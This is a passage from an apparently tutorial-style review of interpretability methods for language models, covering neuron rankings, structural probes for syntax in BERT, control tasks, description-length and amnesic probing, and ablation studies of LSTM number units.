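C comes first and B second on both scores, but neither score shows that the two together pick out the cities without error.

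Mu and Andreas used the overlap mainly to describe neurons. They searched for the logical combination of concepts, such as "cat or car, and white", whose mask best matched a neuron's. In a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, they found a gender-sensitive neuron that was active for contradictions when the first sentence contained "man". Checking every combination would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in their setting, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). Mu and Andreas extended only the most promising combinations at each step, so their search may have missed a better description.

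Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to choose neurons by how well they predict a concept together. With an ordinary probe, one would train 768 classifiers to find BERT's best single neuron, then 767 more to find its best partner, and so on. Getting to 50 neurons would take around 38,400 training runs. They avoided this by assuming that the activations for each value v of an attribute follow a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions:

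p(v | h) ∝ p(v) × N(h | μ_v, Σ_v)

Here h is the activation vector, μ_v is the average vector for value v, and Σ_v records how the neurons vary together. To get the probe for a subset of neurons, one only has to delete the other neurons' entries from μ_v and Σ_v. A single training run is therefore enough to evaluate any subset. The method first picks the neuron that best predicts held-out labels, then the neuron that adds most to the first, and continues in this way. (A later method, k-sparse probing, limits the classifier to k neurons.)

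Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages. On average, 35 of multilingual BERT's 768 neurons were enough to recover a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical attribute, and further neurons added less and less. Two neurons could largely separate the English past tense from the present. The researchers preferred to measure mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce the uncertainty about the attribute, because accuracy can mislead. In Latin, their probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value does as well, and the mutual information was about zero.

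The Gaussian assumption doesn't hold for every neuron, and a greedy search can miss a good set of neurons that are weak individually. Even so, *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found the Gaussian probe more accurate than the linear probe and two newer probes on 29 combinations of language and attribute, except when the number of neurons was large.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

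Researchers usually tested a ranking by training a classifier on its top neurons, and most used the same type of classifier that had produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier, since a strong classifier can do well even with badly chosen neurons.

To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier, they gave the top neurons from each ranking to both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. The rankings were linear, Gaussian and Probeless, the reverse of each, and a random one. For the linear ranking, they averaged each neuron's absolute weights over all labels, because the original algorithm gives each label an equal share of the top places. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, the original algorithm would take five from each, including three unimportant ones. The experiments covered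 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, from nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers of multilingual BERT.

In almost half of these, proper rankings did better than the random one, and the random one did better than the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random neurons, or even with the bottom-ranked ones, than the linear classifier was with its own top neurons. In other cases, few of the informative neurons had a Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian classifier failed, and the linear classifier beat it even when using a reversed ranking.

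The Gaussian classifier succeeded partly by memorising each word's label. Antverg and Belinkov showed this with a control task, in which a classifier has to learn arbitrary labels for words. The Gaussian ranking was still useful, because the linear classifier did better with the neurons it selected than with those from its own ranking when only a few were used, though its own ranking was better for larger numbers of neurons.

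### Changing the top neurons

Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism was that all these tests measure what a classifier can decode, not what the model uses. They therefore changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at which words the model then predicted.

Ablation was nearly useless for this. Setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually had no effect on the output, which fits with the redundancy that Dalvi and colleagues found. Ablating 600 or 700 neurons made the model predict mostly nonsensical punctuation.

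They had more success with shifting the neurons towards another value of the attribute:

h_new = h + α × (q(z′) − q(z))

For example, q(z) could be the average vector of present-tense verbs and q(z′) that of past-tense verbs. The factor α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreases to zero at the bottom of the ranking, and only the top k neurons change. Antverg and Belinkov counted a change as successful if the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes", but not "prepared". When they shifted 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, using the Probeless ranking, 37% of the predictions changed in the intended way. Ablating the same neurons produced no such changes.

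The table gives the success rate at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

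Probeless had the highest success rate in most cases and usually needed the fewest neurons, although its classification results were mostly worse than those of the other two. The Gaussian ranking, which had done well in classification with few neurons, was generally the worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

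The general point is convincing, but the test favours Probeless. The shift moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by the size of that difference. For the same number of neurons, it therefore tends to choose those that the shift moves furthest. Probeless also caused more unintended errors than the other rankings, which suggests that some of the neurons it selects serve other purposes too. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, its advantage over the linear ranking was much less clear. For English number, no ranking achieved a success rate above 17% in multilingual BERT.

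### Comparing the rankings by a vote

Two years later, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for ranking neurons on BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLM-R. Three use linear probes that differ only in their penalty: L1 (lasso), L2 (ridge) and the elastic net. The others are Probeless, mask overlap and the Gaussian probe.

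They first showed that the usual test is not very informative. For each part of speech, they trained a classifier to distinguish words of that class from an equal number of other words, so guessing would be right half the time. The first two columns of numbers below show the classifiers' average accuracies on BERT.

| Ranking | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap with the other rankings |
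|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 |
| Mask overlap | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 |
| L1 (lasso) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 |
| L2 (ridge) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 |
| Elastic net | not given | not given | 0.258 |
| Gaussian | not given | not given | 0.086 |

Thirty random neurons reach an accuracy of 0.81, and 100 random neurons do as well as the 30 that Probeless ranks highest. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's capacity to learn the task by itself. Redundancy could also explain it, because if many neurons carry information about parts of speech, a random sample will include some. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, high accuracy is weak evidence that a ranking has found the right neurons. Fan and colleagues also think the test favours rankings from linear probes, since it also uses a linear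 classifier. Ridge does come out ahead, but lasso is hardly better than Probeless.

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons, so Fan and colleagues compared the methods with each other. They assumed that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. For each pair of methods, they took the top neurons from each ranking and divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one. A method's score, in the last column of the table, is its average overlap with the other methods, using the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12.

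The abstract's claim that the methods "share over 60% of their rankings" is true only of the closest pairs. In BERT, Probeless and the elastic net shared up to 66% of their top neurons, and lasso and the elastic net up to 64%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. The highest average overlap was 0.269, for Probeless. Some of the gap between 66% and 0.269 arises because Fan and colleagues define the two figures differently. Two lists of 50 with 33 neurons in common share 66%, but they contain 67 different neurons between them, so their overlap is 33/67, or 0.49. The rest of the gap reflects real disagreement between the methods. The methods agreed more on the other models, where the average overlap for Probeless was between 0.39 and 0.47 in RoBERTa and between about 0.34 and 0.44 in XLM-R, depending on the layer.

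The methods disagreed more about the last layers. To compare them there, Fan and colleagues used a second score, which compares each method's list with a combined list that gives more points to neurons near the top. From layer 6 to layer 12 of BERT, the elastic net's score fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. In the last layer of RoBERTa, ridge scored 0.510 and the elastic net 0.380. Fan and colleagues suspect that the neurons there are highly correlated. If so, an L2 penalty would help because it keeps correlated neurons.

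Voting favours methods that resemble one another. Fan and colleagues call a group of such methods a lobby, and three of their six voters are linear probes. They repeated the comparison between Probeless and the elastic net with different sets of voters. The elastic net won in only three cases, all with lasso among the voters. When the voters were ridge, mask overlap and the Gaussian probe, Probeless won by 0.265 to 0.229, so its lead doesn't depend on lasso's vote.

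When methods as different as Probeless and the elastic net both rank a neuron highly, the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one formula. But the neuron may still not represent the concept, because all six methods use the same labels and can make the same mistake. For example, if a neuron responds to capital letters, every method may rank it highly for proper nouns. Disagreement doesn't show that a ranking is wrong either, since two methods may have picked different neurons that carry the same information. Comparing rankings also doesn't show whether the model uses the neurons.

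## Probing the whole representation: syntax trees in BERT

Neuron rankings score neurons individually, but a concept can also lie along a direction that involves hundreds of neurons. In the residual stream, the coordinates are in principle arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect concepts to align with single neurons. Many researchers therefore studied what they could read from the whole activation vector instead.

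### The difference between two averages

The simplest way to find a direction for a labelled concept needs no training. One averages the activation vectors of the words that have the concept, averages those of the words that don't, and subtracts:

v = mean(h, with the concept) − mean(h, without it)

Probeless ranks neurons by the size of this difference. If we keep the signs, the differences give a direction, which is v = (−1, 1.5, 2.7) for the cities in the invented sentence about Ana's journey. A word's score is the sum of its three activations, each multiplied by its weight in v. Rome scores 8.4 and Oslo 12.6, while the next highest word, Ana, scores 3.9.

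The weight on neuron A is −1 because two of the other five words are past-tense verbs, which has nothing to do with cities. A difference of means reflects every average difference between the two groups, so the words without the concept should resemble the words with it in every other respect.

### From a direction to a tree

A direction gives each word one score, which is enough for a concept like "city". Syntax is harder because it concerns the relations between words. In a dependency tree, every word except the root is linked to the word it modifies or completes, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef"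 is one link from "was", and "store" is four links from it.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether such trees are present in the vectors of BERT and of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. Neither model had seen a parse tree in training. A model's vectors contain much besides syntax, so Hewitt and Manning did not expect plain distances between them to match the tree. They looked for a matrix B that keeps the relevant part of each vector h, so that

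‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

B has one column for each neuron and k rows, which the researcher chooses. Training adjusts B on sentences with known trees to minimise

loss = Σ (1/n²) Σ | links(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

The inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence of n words, and the outer sum runs over all sentences. The same B has to work for every sentence.

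### The calculation for a four-word sentence

In "Ana quickly left Rome", the verb is the root and the other three words depend directly on it. Suppose a layer with three neurons represents "Ana" as (1, 0, 0), "quickly" as (0, 1, 0), "left" as (3, 0, 3) and "Rome" as (0, 0, 1), and that training has produced a matrix B with rows (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0).

For Ana and "left", the difference between the vectors is (−2, 0, −3). Multiplying it by the first row of B gives −2 + 3 = 1, and multiplying it by the second row gives 0, so the squared length of the result is 1² + 0² = 1. The other pairs work the same way.

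| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, left | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| quickly, left | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| left, Rome | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Ana, quickly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| quickly, Rome | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana, Rome | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Before the transformation, the verb is far from every other word because of its large activations on the first and third neurons. B subtracts one from the other, so they cancel. Only the distance between Ana and Rome is still off by 2. The loss includes each pair in both orders, so for this sentence it is (2 + 2)/4² = 0.25. With a third row, B could fit all six distances exactly.

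Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, but left why as an open question. Geometry may be part of the reason. With ordinary distances, Ana, "quickly" and Rome would each have to be 1 from the verb and 2 from one another. At most two points can meet these conditions, by lying on opposite sides of the verb. With squared distances, all three words can meet them by lying 1 from the verb in perpendicular directions, since 1² + 1² = 2. Any tree fits exactly if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

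To turn the predicted distances into a tree, one links the closest words first and skips any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. In the example, the resulting minimum spanning tree contains the three correct links despite the error. The main score, UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the percentage of links that are correct, ignoring their direction and grammatical type. Linking each word to its neighbour would get two of the three links right, for a score of 67%.

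Distances alone do not show which of two linked words governs the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix B so that the squared length of Bh matches a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root.

### Scores for BERT and ELMo

They trained and tested the probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with parse trees, and compared them with four baselines. One baseline links every word to its neighbour. The other three start from the word vectors in ELMo's layer 0, which don't depend on context. One of these uses the vectors unchanged, another blends each vector with those of nearby words, and the last passes them through an LSTM layer with random weights.

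| Representation | Correct links (UUAS) | Correlation with true distances | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link every word to its neighbour | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Layer 0, blended with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Layer 0, through a random LSTM | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
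| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

The most important comparison is with the random LSTM. Its vectors are as large as ELMo's and depend on context, and its probe had the same training data, but that probe found 17 to 23 percentage points fewer links than the probes on the trained models. Its trees mostly linked each word to the next, with simple deviations. This suggests that a probe of this kind can't learn to parse from just any informative vectors.

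Hewitt and Manning then limited the number of rows in B. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, although the vectors have 768 entries in BERT-base and 1,024 in the other two models. The probe therefore needs only a small subspace (a limited set of directions and their combinations) to reach its best accuracy. The subspace was about the same size for all three models, and Hewitt and Manning could not explain why.

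About one link in six is wrong even for BERT-large. The blog post shows trees in which the probe attaches "the" to a verb, a mistake no parser would make. In the same examples, the probe places the subject close to its verb even when several plural nouns come between them. It does this even when the verb has the wrong number, so it is probably not just matching singular with singular. But the post shows only a few sentences and leaves a proper study to later work.

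The structural probe tests a narrow claim about geometry, and other designs recover more of the syntax tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared it with an equally simple conventional parser, which had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances cannot represent a link's presence, type and direction at the same time. Its Polar Probe predicts all three. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies both probes to newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still follows Hewitt and Manning's procedure, using a matrix B with 64 rows.

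### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Parse trees and part-of-speech tags come from human annotators, and a probe trained on many of them might learn to produce them without much help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of the word, so that "run" might count as a preposition throughout. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this control task. A probe can only succeed by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the word's tag. They then calculated

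selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for ELMo's layer 1. A probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network, so it can learn more complicated rules than a linear probe can.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
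| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the probe predicted random tags almost as accurately as real ones, and its accuracy on the real tags was only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe's. Even the linear probe memorised many random tags. Dropout, the most common way of limiting such probes, did not reliably reduce this memorisation, but smaller hidden layers did.

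Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in layer 1, so the probe relies more on word identity there. Layer 1 would then give higher accuracy without representing parts of speech any better.

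Hewitt and Liang did not run control tasks on the structural probe. Their closest experiment tested probes that predict individual dependency links. Its control task randomly assigns each vocabulary word one of three rules, so that every occurrence of the word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on the control task (93.0%) than on the real links (92.3%). A simpler probe, which multiplies the two words' vectors through one matrix, was more selective but found only 89.0% of the real links. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may sometimes need the more powerful probe.

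*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity misleads. Its method, which prompts the language model for the labels, was the most selective probe by other tests. But it reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The paper questions the control-task assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. A representation that makes words easy to recognise also makes random word labels easier to learn.

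### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to choose the size of their probes by hand to get useful differences. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning to predict the labels. Suppose Alice has the activation vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that their shared probe gives to the correct label. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99.

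Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the cost must include it. In the version that is easier to carry out, the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both of them train a probe on those labels, which she uses to encode the labels up to 0.2%. They then train a new probe on everything sent so far and continue in growing blocks. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block of labels | their vectors)

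where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the vectors make a concept easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the total stays small. If the probe has to memorise, the early blocks are expensive. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and its results agreed with those of the online code.

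Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took almost twice as many bits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten encoded the real tags in fewer bits. With the variational code, training also removes unneeded units from the probe. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

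This addresses much of the concern about choosing a probe by hand, but it still measures only how easily someone outside the model can extract a label.

### The argument for using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which a representation R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

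I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss, in bits per label, is never lower than H(T | R). The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the closest estimate, however complicated that probe is. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation containing the information.

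The argument implies that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. If BERT gives different vectors to different sentences, one could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one label everywhere, so the best method for the task is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, although learning a language involves a lot of it.

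As an alternative baseline they propose a control function, which replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the same word. The gain is the additional information in the contextual vector:

gain = H(T | fixed vector) − H(T | contextual vector)

They estimated it for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using fixed vectors from fastText. For parts of speech, the gain was positive in only five languages. In English, the remaining uncertainty fell from 0.39 to 0.23 bits, a gain of 4.4% of the original 3.61 bits. For the grammatical type of a dependency link, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages but never exceeded about 12%.

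Some of the estimated gains were negative, although the true gain cannot be. This happened because the probes, trained on limited data, fit one kind of vector better than the other. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) states that the estimate is accurate when the probe comes about equally close to the true distribution on both tasks.

The theorem is correct under its assumption, but it does not undermine Hewitt and Manning's result. A random LSTM presumably also gives different sentences different vectors, so its output would contain as much information about syntax as BERT's. Yet the structural probe recovers 59.8% of the links from the random LSTM and up to 82.5% from BERT. The information differs in format, which matters because a model's later layers have to use it too. Pimentel and colleagues concede that researchers may be after ease of extraction,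 and call for a rigorous definition of it. Description length is one candidate for that definition.

### Removing parts of speech from BERT

None of these measures shows whether BERT uses the information a probe can extract. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by deleting a property from the activation vectors and checking whether BERT became worse at predicting words.

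They removed the property by repeated projection, a method called iterative nullspace projection. One trains a linear probe for the property, takes its direction w (scaled to length 1) and subtracts each vector's component along it:

h_new = h − (w · h) w

That probe can no longer distinguish the labels, but another direction may still carry some of the information. The method therefore trains a new probe on the changed vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. With twelve part-of-speech tags, each probe has twelve directions, and each round removes all of them.

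In the invented sentence about Ana's journey, suppose the first probe for cities uses the direction (0, 1, 1). Projecting out this direction turns Rome and Oslo into (0, 0, 0), June into (0, 3, −3), May into (0, 1.5, −1.5) and Ana into (0, −1.5, 1.5), and leaves the verbs unchanged. No linear probe can now separate the cities from all the other words, because the cities lie halfway between Ana and May. A linear probe that counts Ana as a third city could still do better than labeling every word "not a city", so the procedure needs another round. A nonlinear probe could still identify the cities as the words whose neurons are all zero.

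Deleting many directions damages a model regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows their results for the final layer of BERT-base. The words were visible in the input, and BERT reproduced about 94% of them correctly before the deletions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
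|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the twelve part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's word accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4 or 5. To check that losing the tags caused the drop, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tag as an extra input and retrained the output step, which raised accuracy to 97.3%.

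Elazar and colleagues then hid each word behind a mask, as in BERT's training, so BERT had to guess it from context. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, mostly on grammatical words. For determiners such as "the" it fell from 82% to 17%, and for conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while for nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often put nouns or verbs where grammatical words belonged. In the sentences they inspected, it guessed "rotate" for "and", and "say" for "of".

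Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode from the final layer but that BERT doesn't use there. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information there did no harm. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since in the masked version removing them from the middle layers had the largest effect, although it was small for phrase starts.

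The experiment is less informative about syntax. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the vector's 768 directions to remove information about the types of dependency link, which left little of the vector. For masked words, accuracy fell to 4.67% whether they deleted those directions or random ones. By their own criterion, this is no evidence that BERT uses the links. They also did not remove the subspace that the structural probe finds, so the experiment does not show whether BERT uses the tree geometry.

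Elazar and colleagues warn that their method removes only linear information about a property, and that it can also remove other properties that correlate with the labels. In some cases, probes were more accurate on a later layer than on the layer from which they had removed the property.

### Controls on newer models

Control tasks remain standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers have also adapted them to test for shortcuts other than memorising words.

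*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning lead to success when patched into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among the states at each position, so that a probe trained on them could still use position but nothing more specific.

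All 50 probes beat this control. Their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Position alone therefore does not explain the probes' success. The result covers one kind of prediction in two fairly small models, and, as with all control tasks, it rules out only the shortcut the researchers tested.

### Belinkov's review and the need for labels

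In *Probing Classifiers* (2022), a review of the debate, Belinkov concludes that high probe accuracy is evidence of a correlation between a representation and a property, but does not establish whether the model uses the property in its predictions. He also discusses the choice of baseline and classifier, and the risk of mistaking a result about one labelled dataset for one about a general linguistic ability. These are reasons to combine probes with controls and interventions, but probes are still useful for finding where to intervene.

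Belinkov's review also points out that someone has to define the property in advance, a limitation that controls cannot remove. This applies to a difference of means, neuron rankings, the structural probe and amnesic probing, which needs labels to decide what to delete. Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on one system of grammar, Stanford Dependencies. Using distances made the probe less dependent on some of that system's conventions, such as whether a preposition or its noun heads the phrase, but the target was still a tree defined by linguists. If BERT also organised sentences by a principle that no linguist had described, the probe would not find it. At most, the probe would score lower, which would not show what the principle was.

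## Finding neurons by their effect on the output: knowledge neurons

Researchers don't need labelled activations if they start from the model's predictions. They change neurons, see which changes affect the output, and then study what those neurons do.

### Removing neurons one at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues used ablation to find out how an LSTM makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb has to be singular to agree with "boy", although the plural "cars" is closer. For each sentence, they checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then repeated the test for each of the network's 1,300 units, setting only that unit to zero.

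Two units had an exceptional effect when ablated, unit 776 only when the subject was plural and unit 988 only when it was singular.

| Sentences | Unit removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| the boys near Pat greet | 776 | 68.9% | 39.9% |
| the boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
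| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| Natural sentences | 776 | 93.9% | 75.3% |

On the natural sentences, removing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so without the constructed ones they might have missed it.

Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units store the subject's number and keep it until the verb. Both hold the forget gate f near 1 and the input gate i near 0 between the subject and the verb. The signal to do so seems to come from a third unit, 1150, found with a probe for syntactic depth. Its activity rises between the subject and the verb and drops right after the verb. Its connections to the number units' forget gates are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average connection, and those to their input gates are 16 and 7 standard deviations below it. The ablations show that the number units matter, and these connections explain how the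 network keeps the nouns in between from overwriting the stored number.

### Why ablation has trouble with groups

In easier sentences, such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit barely lowered accuracy. Lakretz and colleagues could still decode the subject's number from the rest of the network. They also used connections to singular and plural verbs in the output layer to identify ten more units, which encode the number of the most recent noun. Ablating all ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten did. Removing units one at a time had missed these ten, presumably because the others make up for the loss of any one.

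Searching for such a group by ablation alone would take far too long. With 1,300 units, there are 844,350 pairs and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ groups of ten. Sajjad and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Some researchers estimate a group's importance from the effect of removing each neuron alone. Others extend only the most promising groups, train a second model to choose what to remove, or cluster similar neurons and ablate whole clusters. All of these approximations can miss the best group.

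### Neurons that recur in separately trained translation models

Researchers can also narrow the search to neurons that several models develop independently. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues trained 18 LSTM models, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English. They ranked the 500 neurons in a model's top encoder layer by the same cross-model correlation score that Dalvi and colleagues used. Ablating the top 50 lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50.

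They also compared the models using SVCCA, which finds the directions two networks share most closely. Removing only five of these directions lowered the score by about 15 points. The top directions mostly encoded specific words, whereas many of the top single neurons encoded a word's position in the sentence. Information about the word itself was apparently spread over many neurons, so it was easier to remove along a direction than one neuron at a time.

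The tense neuron in the English-Arabic model was positive for the present and negative for the past. It recognised irregular forms such as "held", but it was also weakly positive on nouns like "videos", probably because their final "s" resembles a verb ending. For each of the five target languages, at least one other model had a neuron whose correlation with this one was 0.5 or more in absolute value. In the models that only copied English, the highest value was 0.33, perhaps because copying doesn't require working out a verb's tense.

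To change the tense of a translation, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual and then replaced the neuron's activation on the verb with

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activations for the old and the new tense, and β sets how far and in which direction to move the activation. They chose the neurons for this experiment with a classifier trained on tagged translations, not with the correlation ranking, so this part did require labels.

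In the English-Spanish model, changing one neuron turned the past into the present in 67% of cases and the present into the past in 49%. Many of the failures were partial, because the translated verb no longer had any tense. At the best setting, translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points. Grammatical number and gender were harder to control. Even changing five neurons succeeded in only 37% of cases for number and 21% for gender, which Bau and colleagues attribute to a more distributed representation.

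Some of their examples required extreme values. To put "supported" into the present tense, they set the neuron to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, although the outputs of an LSTM normally lie between −1 and 1. The verb changed as intended, but with values this extreme, the experiment is weak evidence of what the neuron does in ordinary translation.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

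Later work moved from LSTMs to transformers and from grammar to facts. It started from a new interpretation of the MLP block, which computes g(x · W_in) · W_out. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compared this computation to a lookup. Each column of W_in is a key, and the closer the token's vector x is to it, the higher the neuron's activation. This activation multiplies the neuron's row of W_out, which is the value.

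They tested the keys on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For ten random keys in each layer, graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each key most and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more of them shared a topic, such as television shows. Three passages out of 25 is a lenient threshold, and only one person annotated each key, but the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages.

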